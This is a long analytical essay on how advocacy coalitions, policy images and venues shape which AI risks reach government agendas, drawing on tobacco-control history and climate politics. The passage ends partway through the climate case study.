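# How competing advocacy coalitions shape which AI risks reach the policy agenda

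## How coalitions influence which problems governments take up

The policy agenda is the set of problems that public officials are actively working on. It is always far shorter than the list of problems people want them to work on, because time spent on one subject is unavailable for another. Groups with a stake therefore compete over what goes on it. Artificial intelligence is one of the newer subjects of this competition. Since about 2017, researchers, campaigners and at times AI companies themselves have pressed governments to act on biased decision software, facial recognition, chatbots that harm children, the power demand of data centres and the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Some of these concerns have led to hearings, bills and laws. Others have led to no action, or have advanced in some countries or cities and stalled in others.

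In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Signé (2026) observes that similar problems can be treated very differently depending on who already controls access to the institutions that decide. The seriousness of a problem therefore does not by itself explain whether governments take it up. Of the theories political scientists have proposed to explain this, the advocacy coalition framework gives most weight to organised groups and their beliefs, while its two best-known rivals give more weight to public understanding of an issue and to timing.

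### Reaching the agenda and winning a decision

Groups that are good at getting a problem onto the agenda can be poor at getting a law passed. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues that separates these two stages. In an "agenda window", advocates attach a proposal to a problem that officials have come to recognise. In a later "decision window", they need votes, and veto powers and party numbers start to matter. Øvald has since revised the model, arguing that the agenda window often yields only a commitment to act, which a different set of people, skilled in bargaining, must then turn into law. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) argue in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that major change requires access to the agenda, but that access does not guarantee change because opponents often weaken a reform at the decision stage.

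Researchers measure attention by counting, as Baumgartner and colleagues did for American crime policy in the late 1960s. They tracked press stories about crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime and justice. All three rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures later diverged, and the researchers concluded that nobody could single out one as the primary cause.

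Of those three, only the hearings record what officials were doing. For AI, too, hearings, bills and executive orders are evidence that a problem is on the policy agenda, and an enacted law is evidence that somebody also won a decision. Press coverage and polls should be treated separately, because their influence on officials is part of what needs explaining. A study by Schiff (2024), summarised by Signé, supports this separation. It compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress and found that the public tended to lead. This pattern held for economic issues but not for ethics, even though policymakers were paying more and more attention to ethical debates. If the public did not drive that increase, something else did, and organised groups are an obvious candidate.

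### The advocacy coalition framework

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s. They disliked the textbook picture of policymaking as a tidy sequence of stages and thought political scientists paid too little attention to scientific and technical information. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt describe the framework's parts, which build on one another.

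The unit of analysis is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory, and the people who regularly try to influence policy on that topic there. Older accounts looked mainly at legislative committees, agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added scientists, consultants, journalists and anyone else who regularly tries to influence policy. Subsystems can overlap or sit inside one another. For example, a town's water subsystem is part of a regional one, which is part of a national one, and it also overlaps with transport.

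People in a subsystem cannot take in everything that bears on their subject, so they filter it through beliefs, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies to every subject. Policy core beliefs concern the main problem in the subsystem and the main remedy for it. Secondary beliefs concern details. A campaigner might believe that the state should protect individuals against powerful companies (deep core), that developers should be liable for harm their AI models cause (policy core), and that claimants should have three years to sue (secondary). Under pressure, she will give up the three-year period long before she gives up her belief in developer liability.

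An advocacy coalition consists of actors who both share policy core beliefs and coordinate their behaviour to a nontrivial degree. Coordination can be strong, as when groups draw up and carry out a joint plan, or weak, as when they share information or adjust their actions to suit a common goal. Studies usually find between one and five coalitions in a policy subsystem. Where policy core beliefs are in dispute, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the division between allies and opponents to remain stable for about a decade. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed evidence, with some members staying in their coalitions and others defecting.

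Coalitions also hold together because of what Sabatier and his co-authors named the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. The psychological explanation is that people remember losses better than gains, so an opponent's victories stand out. People who overestimate their opponents also overestimate the harm of doing nothing, which makes them more willing to put effort into an alliance. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015) examined the idea in nine Swiss policy processes. Interest groups, political parties and powerful actors showed the devil shift more than state bodies and weak actors did. The evidence was stronger for exaggerated malice than for exaggerated power, which fits earlier studies. A coalition's claims about its opponents' malice are therefore likely to be exaggerated, though its claims about their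 power may be accurate.

A coalition's ability to act on its beliefs depends on its resources. Weible and Nohrstedt list six: formal legal authority, public opinion, information, people it can mobilise, money, and skilful leadership. Legal authority is the most valuable, and a dominant coalition almost by definition has it, because its members include officials who make the decisions. A coalition short of money may compensate with sympathetic officials or large numbers of volunteers.

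Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised researchers to follow a subsystem for ten years or more. A shorter period may include a law's passage but not its results or the reaction to them, and it gives coalitions little time to learn. This requirement is hard to meet for AI, because the disputes that began in 2017 are only now approaching ten years.

Four paths can lead to a change of policy:

- events outside the subsystem, such as an election or an economic crisis;
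- events inside it, such as a failure of the very thing that the subsystem regulates, after which people are quicker to assign blame;
- learning, when members of a coalition change their beliefs in the light of experience or evidence;
- negotiated agreement, most likely in a "hurting stalemate", where both sides find the present situation unacceptable and neither has another institution to turn to.

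Learning across coalition lines is the most demanding of these. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected it when conflict is moderate, professional norms prevail in the forum, and the problem has accepted data and theory. A danger that has not yet materialised is unlikely to meet the last condition. Even without such learning, technical information can have an effect by persuading brokers, whose main concern is to limit conflict and find a reasonable settlement.

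No path is sufficient by itself. An event has to shift resources between coalitions, or a coalition has to exploit it, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that how coalitions exploit events is largely unknown. Another hypothesis is that the core of a government programme will survive as long as the coalition that created it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher level of government imposes a change. A coalition that has lost at the state level therefore has good reason to take its case to the national government.

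### Images, venues and windows

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the observation that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at once. Most issues, most of the time, stay in subsystems, communities of specialists who work out of public view and make small adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call a single interest's control of a subsystem a policy monopoly. A favourable policy image supports the monopoly. This image is the prevailing public understanding of the issue, part fact and part emotion. American civil nuclear power had a monopoly while the public associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse after opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

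Images work together with venues, the institutions with authority to decide, such as courts, agencies, committees, state legislatures and city councils. Each has its own participants, language and limits, so an argument that fails in one may succeed in another. Venue shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to favour one's position. Signé, drawing on work by Pralle, adds that advocates also choose venues in less calculated ways, by experimenting, learning as they go, and picking those that suit their organisation's identity and skills. In a related tactic, subsystem shopping, advocates attach a new issue to an established policy field such as insurance or hiring. The American system, with its federal structure and overlapping jurisdictions, offers unusually many venues. That usually helps defenders of the status quo, who need to block a proposal only once. But a state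 may act on a problem that has stalled at the federal level, and once several institutions are competing to deal with an issue, change can come very fast.

Baumgartner and Jones based their argument on long histories of eight American issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and child abuse. In their 1991 book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, they described their subject as how powerful economic interests can lose. They argued that every policy has several competing images, but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time.

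John Kingdon's theory gives luck a larger role. It describes three "streams" that run through politics more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a matter for government. In the policy stream, experts and analysts work on proposals, often for years and before anyone has asked for them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Governments take up a problem when the three streams meet in a short-lived "policy window", usually with the help of a policy entrepreneur, someone who has a proposal ready and the persistence to push it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present the theory as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Cairney and Zahariadis (2013) point out in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can jump overnight,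 but policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are also willing and able to solve the problem.

A focusing event, a sudden and visible occurrence such as an accident, can open a policy window, but does not always do so. Signé cites Birkland's finding that the effect depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Coalitions therefore matter in this theory, although they seem at first to have little place in it.

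The three accounts differ most clearly in how they explain the effects of a single event, such as a widely reported death involving a consumer product. Under the coalition framework, one would expect organisations to stay on the same sides, and a new law to pass only if the death moved money, members, public support or legal authority from one side to the other. Baumgartner and Jones would look at how newspapers describe the product and which committees and courts have begun to claim authority over it. They would argue that policy could swing sharply even if no specialist changed their mind. Kingdon would ask whether anybody had a workable bill ready and whether the government had a reason to want it; the same death a year earlier might have led to nothing. The theories also differ about incumbents, whom the coalition framework treats as hard to dislodge and whom Baumgartner and Jones regard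 as strong until they lose power, rather abruptly.

These contrasts are less sharp than they look. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally treated large outside shocks as necessary for major policy change, so a clear case of major change without one would have counted against their theory. Since Sabatier and Weible expanded the list to four paths in 2007, almost any change fits at least one of them. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness, and critics have asked whether it generates testable hypotheses or only provides terms for describing events afterwards. It makes sense to use all three theories as guides to what to look for in a case, and to be wary of any claim that one of them explains a case because its terms can describe it.

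### Finding coalitions in what people say

Researchers who study coalitions have to show who belongs to which one. One widely used method is discourse network analysis, which Leifeld (2017) explains in detail in *Discourse Network Analysis*. The researcher reads newspaper articles, testimony or similar documents and labels each relevant statement with its speaker, its date, the claim it concerns, and whether the speaker agrees or disagrees with that claim. A computer then links actors who take the same position on the same claim.

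In this invented example, four organisations have commented publicly on five statements about AI policy, except that the Venture Forum has not commented on the fifth.

| Statement | Civic League | Safety Fund | Software Alliance | Venture Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers should test models before release | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| 2. Outside auditors should check the tests | agree | agree | disagree | disagree |
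| 3. Injured users should be able to sue developers | agree | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 4. National law should replace local AI laws | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |
| 5. The state should subsidise computing power | agree | disagree | agree | (silent) |

The strength of each pair's link is the number of statements both accept plus the number both reject. The Civic League and the Safety Fund both accept statements 1, 2 and 3 and both reject statement 4, so their link has a strength of 4. Counting the statements on which a pair takes opposite positions gives a measure of conflict. Organisations that talk more will have more links, so researchers often normalise the count. *Actors in Multi-Sector Transitions* (2023), a study of the German debate on hydrogen, divided each link by the average number of statements the two actors had made. The last column below does the same.

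| Pair | Same position | Opposite position | Normalised link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic League and Safety Fund | 4 | 1 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
| Software Alliance and Venture Forum | 3 | 1 | 3 ÷ 4.5 = 0.67 |
| Civic League and Software Alliance | 2 | 3 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Safety Fund and Software Alliance | 1 | 4 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 |
| Civic League and Venture Forum | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Safety Fund and Venture Forum | 0 | 4 | 0 |

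If the researcher keeps only links of 3 or more, two groups appear: the Civic League with the Safety Fund, and the Software Alliance with the Venture Forum. With a cut-off of 2, a link between the Civic League and the Software Alliance joins all four into a single chain. With a cut-off of 4, only one pair remains. Real studies have far more actors, and researchers can use algorithms to find clusters with dense links inside and sparse links outside, but their choices still affect the result. The researcher also needs to record whether organisations agree. If the researcher had noted only which topics each one mentioned, every pair would have shared four or five, and the Civic League would have looked like an ally of the Venture Forum, which opposes it on everything they have both discussed.

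The choice of which statements to code matters as much. Leifeld warns that coding arguments for and against a single measure tends to produce two camps because of how the coding is set up, whereas coding positions on many different measures can show three or more. He also advises against drawing strong conclusions from how often an actor repeats a point, since journalists decide whom to quote.

Applied to a large body of text, the method can show a coalition losing its dominance. Leifeld coded 7,249 statements on German pensions from 1,879 articles published in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* between 1993 and 2001. According to the University of Konstanz's *Heated Debates*, a coalition of banks, insurance companies and employers' associations gradually displaced the one that had dominated in the early 1990s, and the government's reform followed in 2001. This sequence suggests that the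 challengers' arguments may have won the reform, but a reform already on its way may instead have drawn them into the newspapers.

### Interests, coordination and new subsystems

Banks and insurers in that challenging coalition stood to gain from private pensions, which raises an old complaint that the framework neglects self-interest. A record of public statements cannot show whether they believed what they said or said it for gain. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, accept that empirical studies have concentrated on beliefs about the public good and neglected gain. They propose adding "material beliefs", which concern short-term benefits for an actor or its group, to the framework's tiers of beliefs. They tested this on policy for the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of munitions left in German waters by post-war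 dumping. From interviews and documents covering 2000 to 2021, they found that the pursuit of money and influence at first helped to keep policy unchanged. Later, those interests aligned with environmental aims, and a broad alliance for systematic clearance formed.

This is a fair repair to the theory, since self-interest no longer counts as a problem for it. It helps observers less, because they must still decide which kind of belief lies behind a given statement. A group's actions are better evidence than its words, particularly when it holds its position after the money stops or takes one that costs it money.

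Another objection is that agreement does not show coordination, the second half of the definition of a coalition. The Civic League and the Safety Fund agree on four statements out of five but may never have exchanged an email. *Complex coalitions* (Malkamäki, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of tie among organisations in Finnish climate politics from 2013 to 2020: coordination of resources, agreement in the news media, and endorsement of one another's political content on social media. The resulting groupings were complementary but not identical, so discourse data alone would have given a partly wrong picture of who was working with whom. Researchers can address this by measuring coordination separately, either by asking organisations directly or by tracing jointly drafted bills, shared staff and common campaigns. Without such evidence, they can claim only that the groups agree.

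The most serious objection for AI is that a new subsystem may have no coalitions. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, give three signs of a nascent subsystem: an issue that is new to the agenda or newly framed, little or no existing policy on it, and no settled view of which level of government should deal with it. AI policy showed all three for much of the period since 2017. Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations in three nascent Swiss subsystems, on fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel (22 respondents), food waste (47) and antimicrobial resistance (37). They clustered the respondents once by policy core beliefs and once by preferred policy instruments, and asked each organisation who it strongly coordinated with.

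The organisations clustered differently on core beliefs than on policy instruments. In the fracking case, six organisations, made up of environmental groups and left and green parties, stood apart on core beliefs, while four others, all opponents of a ban, stood apart on instruments. Coordination did not follow shared beliefs either. The 15 food-waste organisations in the smaller core-belief cluster were more likely to work with organisations that did not share their priorities than with those that did. They had 25 per cent of the possible ties to the other cluster, but only 17 per cent of the possible ties to one another. Earlier researchers have called such arrangements "coalitions of convenience".

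Ingold and colleagues' evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from three small surveys in one consensus-minded country, with no mature subsystem for comparison. They also treat maturity as a matter of degree, and coordination over fracking, where there was a specific site and a proposed ban to argue about, already looked more like coordination in older subsystems. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that firm camps existed in the early years of AI policy. It also suggests that old coalitions should reappear when an established subsystem absorbs a new issue, while beliefs should be fragmented and alliances short-lived when the issue forms a subsystem of its own.

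### What would count against a coalition explanation

In hindsight, the groups that wanted a law can easily get credit for it, even if it would have passed without them. Asking what would have happened if beliefs, money or venue had made no difference guards against this error in every case, from tobacco to data centres.

If beliefs had not mattered, organisations would have lined up by commercial or institutional interest alone. They would have given up their central demands as readily as the details, and switched sides when their incentives changed. The resulting bills would not have closely matched any coalition's view of the problem.

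If funding had not affected which problems governments took up, poorly funded causes would have reached hearings about as often as well-funded ones with comparable harms and public concern. Official attention would not have risen after large grants or lobbying campaigns began, or fallen when they ended. A rise in attention that came before the funding is evidence against the funders' importance, even if the sums later became large.

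The same proposal can fare differently before a city council, a state legislature, a court or a national parliament, so advocates can gain by changing venues.

Events and public opinion need the same scrutiny, because either might cause the effects that coalitions take credit for. If events were enough, similar scandals would lead to similar hearings whether or not an organised group was ready to respond. If public opinion were enough, officials would take up the issues that rank highest in polls, and would do so after the polls shifted.

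Researchers cannot rerun history with one factor removed, so they have to compare cases, such as the same risk in two countries, two risks in the same legislature, or the same group before and after a grant. The effects of beliefs and money are the hardest to separate, because funders look for groups that already agree with them. The most informative cases are those in which beliefs and financial interests conflict, as when a grantee opposes its funder's favourite bill or a company backs a rule that will reduce its sales.

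## Tobacco control and the industry's campaign against it

In the early 1950s most Americans saw smoking as an ordinary personal habit, and many doctors smoked. By 2009 thousands of towns and cities had restricted where people could smoke, 46 states had jointly settled with the cigarette companies, and Congress had given a federal agency power to regulate their products. Scientists had published evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer before any of these measures, so a lack of evidence explains only part of the delay.

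The tobacco case is also unusually well documented. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, which allowed researchers to compare what executives told the public with what they wrote to one another.

### How the companies manufactured doubt

In 1953, as newspapers reported experiments on mice that linked cigarettes to cancer, the presidents of five rival tobacco companies met to plan a joint response. The industry hired Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes how the firm's staff considered attacking individual researchers or simply assuring the public that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both ideas as shortsighted. Instead they looked for scientists who already doubted the link, distrusted statistical methods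 or favoured another explanation for cancer. The public would discount an advertisement as self-interested, but science was seen as disinterested.

On 4 January 1954, the tobacco companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on which was responsible, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and promised to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

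The companies held to this "open question" position for more than forty years. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, a federal judge ruled that they had run a decades-long scheme to defraud smokers. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, summarises her findings. She found that the companies had already identified many carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the strategy gave smokers a "psychological crutch" to keep smoking. The brief comes from one side of the case, but an appeals court upheld the fraud ruling in 2009, and the companies' lawyer told that court the companies had not challenged any finding of fact.

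The promised research body became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a board of respected scientists, but Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that some grants bypassed the board. From 1966 company lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million for "special projects". In 1978 Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the council had started as a public relations effort. He added that the special projects served to find scientists who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators.

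The same year, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the industry's lobbying arm to develop and publicise medical evidence that second-hand smoke was harmless. In 1988 three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Over the next five years the centre gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board and $4.0 million to projects reviewed by tobacco executives. Seventy per cent of the projects reviewed by scientists studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of those reviewed by executives concerned second-hand smoke, though most measured exposure rather than health effects. Bero infers that the industry funded the first group to gain credibility and the second to produce material for hearings. Six of the centre's grantees testified to government bodies, all in support of the industry's position.

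In 1998, Barnes and Bero tested whether review articles on passive smoking reached different conclusions when their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 106 reviews they collected, 39 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and 29 of those had authors with industry ties. After allowing for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Bero reports, the odds of a "harmless" conclusion were 88 times as high for industry-linked reviews. The margin of error runs from 16 to 477, so the estimate is very imprecise, but even the lowest value is very large. The companies may have hired people who already agreed with them and changed nobody's mind, but the effect on an official trying to make sense of the literature was much the same.

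In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) recounts how Philip Morris responded with a campaign to change the standard of proof. The company helped to create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which was supposed to look like an independent movement of scientists and policymakers. APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC* (1993) proposed launching the group outside Washington and New York because the public relations firm expected fewer cynical reporters and fewer organised opponents elsewhere. One goal was to prepare a grassroots effort to "assist Philip Morris with its issues". A Philip Morris strategy paper from the same year, quoted in SourceWatch's *ETS (Environmental tobacco smoke) Media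 Strategy*, argues that the company needed a broad coalition because it could destroy the EPA's credibility only if all the agency's other enemies attacked at the same time.

In Europe, the campaign centred on a proposal by Philip Morris that officials disregard any relative risk below 2.0. Relative risk compares how often a disease occurs in exposed and unexposed people, so 1.0 means no difference and 2.0 means the disease is twice as common in exposed people. The largest European study of passive smoking, from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, found relative risks for lung cancer of 1.16 among non-smokers married to smokers and 1.17 among those exposed at work. The proposed rule would have excluded both results however good the study was, even though a small increase in risk can cause many deaths when millions of people are exposed.

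The European Union never adopted the rule, but Philip Morris had more success in the United States. Congress passed a law in 1998 that gave outsiders access to data from federally funded research, and it passed the Data Quality Act in 2000. It added both to spending bills without a hearing, and neither applies to industry-funded research.

The documents are stronger evidence of intent than of effect. APCO was selling its services and had reason to promise a lot. Bero says only that the volume of industry comments "probably delayed" the EPA's report. A legal challenge did then leave the report's standing in doubt until 2002. Addiction, tax revenue and legislators from tobacco-growing states would have slowed regulation even if nobody had paid for any studies.

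### From Congress to city councils and the courts

In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking was a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action" (quoted in *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, moved to require warnings on packets and in advertisements. The industry preferred to deal with Congress, where members from tobacco states held senior positions. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a mild caution on every packet. It also barred states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packets and, until 1969, stopped the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. A second act, signed in 1970, banned cigarette advertising on radio and television but prohibited states from regulating other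 cigarette advertising on health grounds.

Neither act dealt with where people could smoke, and campaigners took that question to city councils. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that the industry had much more difficulty influencing local politicians than state ones. The industry therefore lobbied states to take the power to restrict smoking away from cities, often soon after the first city in a state had acted. In public, usually through other organisations, it argued that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field". Many of the resulting state laws combined preemption with weak restrictions full of exemptions.

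In California, the tobacco industry chose its venues deliberately. In a memo to a colleague at Philip Morris, Merlo (1994) planned a lawsuit against San Francisco, a "flurry of legislative activity" and a ballot initiative, all to secure statewide preemption. The industry had influence over legislators, but voters rejected the initiative that November by more than two to one.

Smokers had been suing the companies since 1954 and had almost always lost, partly because juries accepted that the smokers had chosen the risk. From 1994 state attorneys general sued to recover what their states had spent on treating sick smokers, which avoided that defense because the states had not chosen the risk. In June 1997 they and the companies reached a settlement that needed an act of Congress, but the bill Senator John McCain introduced the following year failed. The attorneys general resumed negotiations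 and signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the main manufacturers in November 1998.

The settlement gave the 46 participating states about $206 billion over 25 years. It restricted marketing, closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and released millions of documents. The HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* lists the parts of McCain's bill that the settlement omitted: broad authority over tobacco for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), $2.5 billion a year for prevention, and fines on the companies of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. The attorneys general had put tobacco firmly on the agenda, but the strongest measures lacked the votes they needed in Congress. The settlement also did little for non-smokers, as *The Continuing Tobacco War* points out, so states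 and cities still had to decide what to do about second-hand smoke.

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes on its own initiative and issued rules against selling and marketing them to children, arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them as too dangerous, but Congress had passed a series of tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed they would stay on sale. The mild labelling law of 1965 thus helped protect the industry from a stronger regulator 35 years later.

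Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which used language from McCain's failed bill. By then Philip Morris supported FDA regulation, but its main rivals opposed it and complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. The act barred states from setting their own product standards but let them restrict sales and smoking.

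### What the studies of preemption counted

Siegel and colleagues (1997), in *Preemption in tobacco control*, counted about 1,006 communities with a tobacco control ordinance at the end of 1995. By their account, the industry had advanced preemptive legislation in 29 states. In the 1996 sessions, legislators introduced 26 bills containing preemption. Only two became law, but one such law could block local ordinances across a whole state, and it usually stayed in force for years. Sponsors also attached preemption to bills that health groups wanted, which forced those groups to choose between losing the bill and losing local control.

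These counts measure the industry's effort, and later researchers looked for its effects. Mowery and colleagues compared the 18 states that preempted local smoking restrictions at the end of 2001 with the rest. The preempting states averaged 35 local ordinances each and the others 81, but the numbers varied so much within each group that the difference was not statistically significant. Indoor workers in preempting states were less likely to have smoke-free workplaces, but that difference also narrowly missed significance. Support for smoke-free rules was significantly lower in preempting states only among current smokers. A comparison at one date also cannot establish whether preemption or lower support came first, since legislators may find preemption easier to pass where fewer people want smoking restrictions.

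*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem by tracking states from 1999 to 2021. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did so after its repeal. In Louisiana, none did before repeal and 21 did afterwards. Across all the states that preempted such laws at some point, preemption was associated with significantly less local activity. But Nevada and Rhode Island had no local laws even when the state allowed them, and 13 localities in Washington passed laws while preemption was in force. Repeal may have followed a change in public attitudes, so some of the later ordinances probably reflect that change rather than the new legal freedom.

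State preemption of local tobacco rules outlasted the scientific dispute. No state repealed a ban on local smoking restrictions until Delaware did so in 2002. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* reports that 23 states had some form of tobacco preemption in March 2018, down from more than 31 at the peak in the 1990s.

### From smokers' choice to bystanders and children

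The companies' most durable argument was that adults were free to take a risk with their own health, but this did not cover people exposed to others' smoke, such as waiters and smokers' children. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. In 1982 the Surgeon General judged the evidence too weak to prove causation, but advised people to avoid the smoke. By 1986 there were 13 studies, and both the Surgeon General and the National Research Council concluded that second-hand smoke caused disease. The National Cancer Institute's *Clean Indoor Air* (2020) dates the end of any genuine controversy to that year.

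Youth smoking became a prominent policy concern in the 1990s. A 1992 federal law threatened to cut grants to states that did not enforce their bans on sales to minors, and the FDA's rules and McCain's proposed fines also addressed youth smoking. The judge in the fraud case later found that the companies had sought out young people as "replacement smokers".

Siegel and colleagues describe a striking rise in local ordinances in the decade beginning around the time of the 1986 reports, which fits the theory that a new policy image produces new policy. The industry evidently believed this too, since it spent heavily to keep open the question of whether second-hand smoke was harmful. But Minnesota restricted smoking in many public places in 1975, before there was good evidence that second-hand smoke caused cancer. Annoyance and a general idea of non-smokers' rights were enough to start the movement,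 and the medical findings then made it much harder to resist.

Policy also changed the public image of smoking. Mowery and colleagues cite studies in which support for smoke-free places increased after the laws took effect, most of all among smokers. Local debates generated news coverage, which may have led other towns to act. If so, preemption blocked ordinances and also prevented the arguments and experience that would have changed people's minds. Baumgartner and Jones's account of images and venues fits this sequence better than an account in which coalitions learn from each other. The companies' own scientists had known about the dangers for decades, but the companies did not change their public position until courts and public opinion had made it untenable.

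### How far the comparison with AI holds

Critics of AI companies often compare them to tobacco companies. *The perils of ignoring history* compares food manufacturers to tobacco companies and finds both similarities and differences in their strategies. Comparing particular methods is more useful than comparing whole industries. Preemption is the closest match, because parts of the AI industry have also asked a higher level of government to override state laws.

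AI lacks a single dominant harm. Tobacco campaigners could disagree about tactics and still help one another, since warnings, taxes and smoke-free offices all reduced exposure to the same smoke. A biased hiring program, a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a loss of control over an advanced model have different victims and need different remedies, so the groups concerned about them can compete for attention. Some of these harms have already happened, and researchers can count them much as epidemiologists counted lung cancers. Human extinction has not happened, so researchers can only forecast it. Someone who doubts such a forecast may be uncertain, unlike a tobacco executive denying what his own laboratory has found.

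The AI industry is also less united than the tobacco industry was. In 1953 the cigarette companies agreed not to compete by suggesting that rival brands were riskier. AI companies advertise their safety work and support different bills, and some warn that their own technology could be catastrophic, which no signatory of the Frank Statement would have done. Such warnings do not prove that a company is acting in the public interest. Philip Morris supported FDA regulation when it was the market leader, and a large AI company may likewise find a rule easier to comply with than its smaller competitors do.

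There is not yet an archive of internal AI company documents comparable in scale to the tobacco archive, although lawsuits over chatbots may produce more documents. Bero notes that most other industries have never had to open their files as tobacco companies did. Without such files, the claim that AI companies privately know their products to be more dangerous than they admit rests largely on inference, and people tend to exaggerate their opponents' malice. Researchers can still repeat the study of the 106 review articles, because it needed only the published conclusions and a reliable record of who had paid the authors.

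## Climate change, think-tank funding and party division

In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Twenty-five years later most Republicans in Congress opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases, and Congress has never passed a national limit on carbon dioxide. Many researchers partly blame conservative foundations and fossil fuel companies, which funded think tanks that questioned climate science or warned about the cost of regulation. The approach resembled the tobacco companies' campaign of doubt, but researchers who study climate funding have fewer internal documents. They rely mainly on tax returns, publications and public testimony, which can show who gave money and what the recipients said, but not what Congress would have done without the funding.

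### How the parties divided

Early disputes were about cost and did not follow party lines. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In 2003 the Senate rejected a proposal by John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, for a national cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

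A few years later agreement seemed to be growing. Fisher, Leifeld and Iwaki (2012), in *Mapping the ideological networks of American climate politics*, applied discourse network analysis to 71 congressional hearings held between 2005 and 2008. In the Republican-controlled Congress of 2005–06, speakers formed two camps, one of Republicans and business groups and the other of Democrats and environmental groups. In the Democratic-controlled Congress of 2007–08, these camps split into smaller, overlapping groups. Opponents of regulation had 79 per cent of the possible links to one another in the earlier Congress and 55 per cent in the later one, while the figure for supporters hardly changed. The table shows how many speakers agreed and disagreed with three statements.

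| Statement | All speakers, 2005–06 | All speakers, 2007–08 | Republican members, 2005–06 | Republican members, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating carbon dioxide will not hurt the economy | 22 for, 23 against | 38 for, 13 against | 0 for, 7 against | 6 for, 5 against |
| Legislation should regulate carbon dioxide | 26 for, 12 against | 40 for, 8 against | 0 for, 5 against | 7 for, 5 against |
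| Legislation should set up cap and trade | 13 for, 8 against | 37 for, 11 against | 0 for, 2 against | 6 for, 5 against |

The biggest change was on economic cost. Some of it probably reflects who was speaking, because Republican members fell from 24 per cent of speakers in the earlier Congress to 5 per cent in the later one. Fisher and her co-authors acknowledge that party control may account for part of their result. Still, some Republicans who spoke in 2007–08 supported regulation, and none had done so two years earlier.

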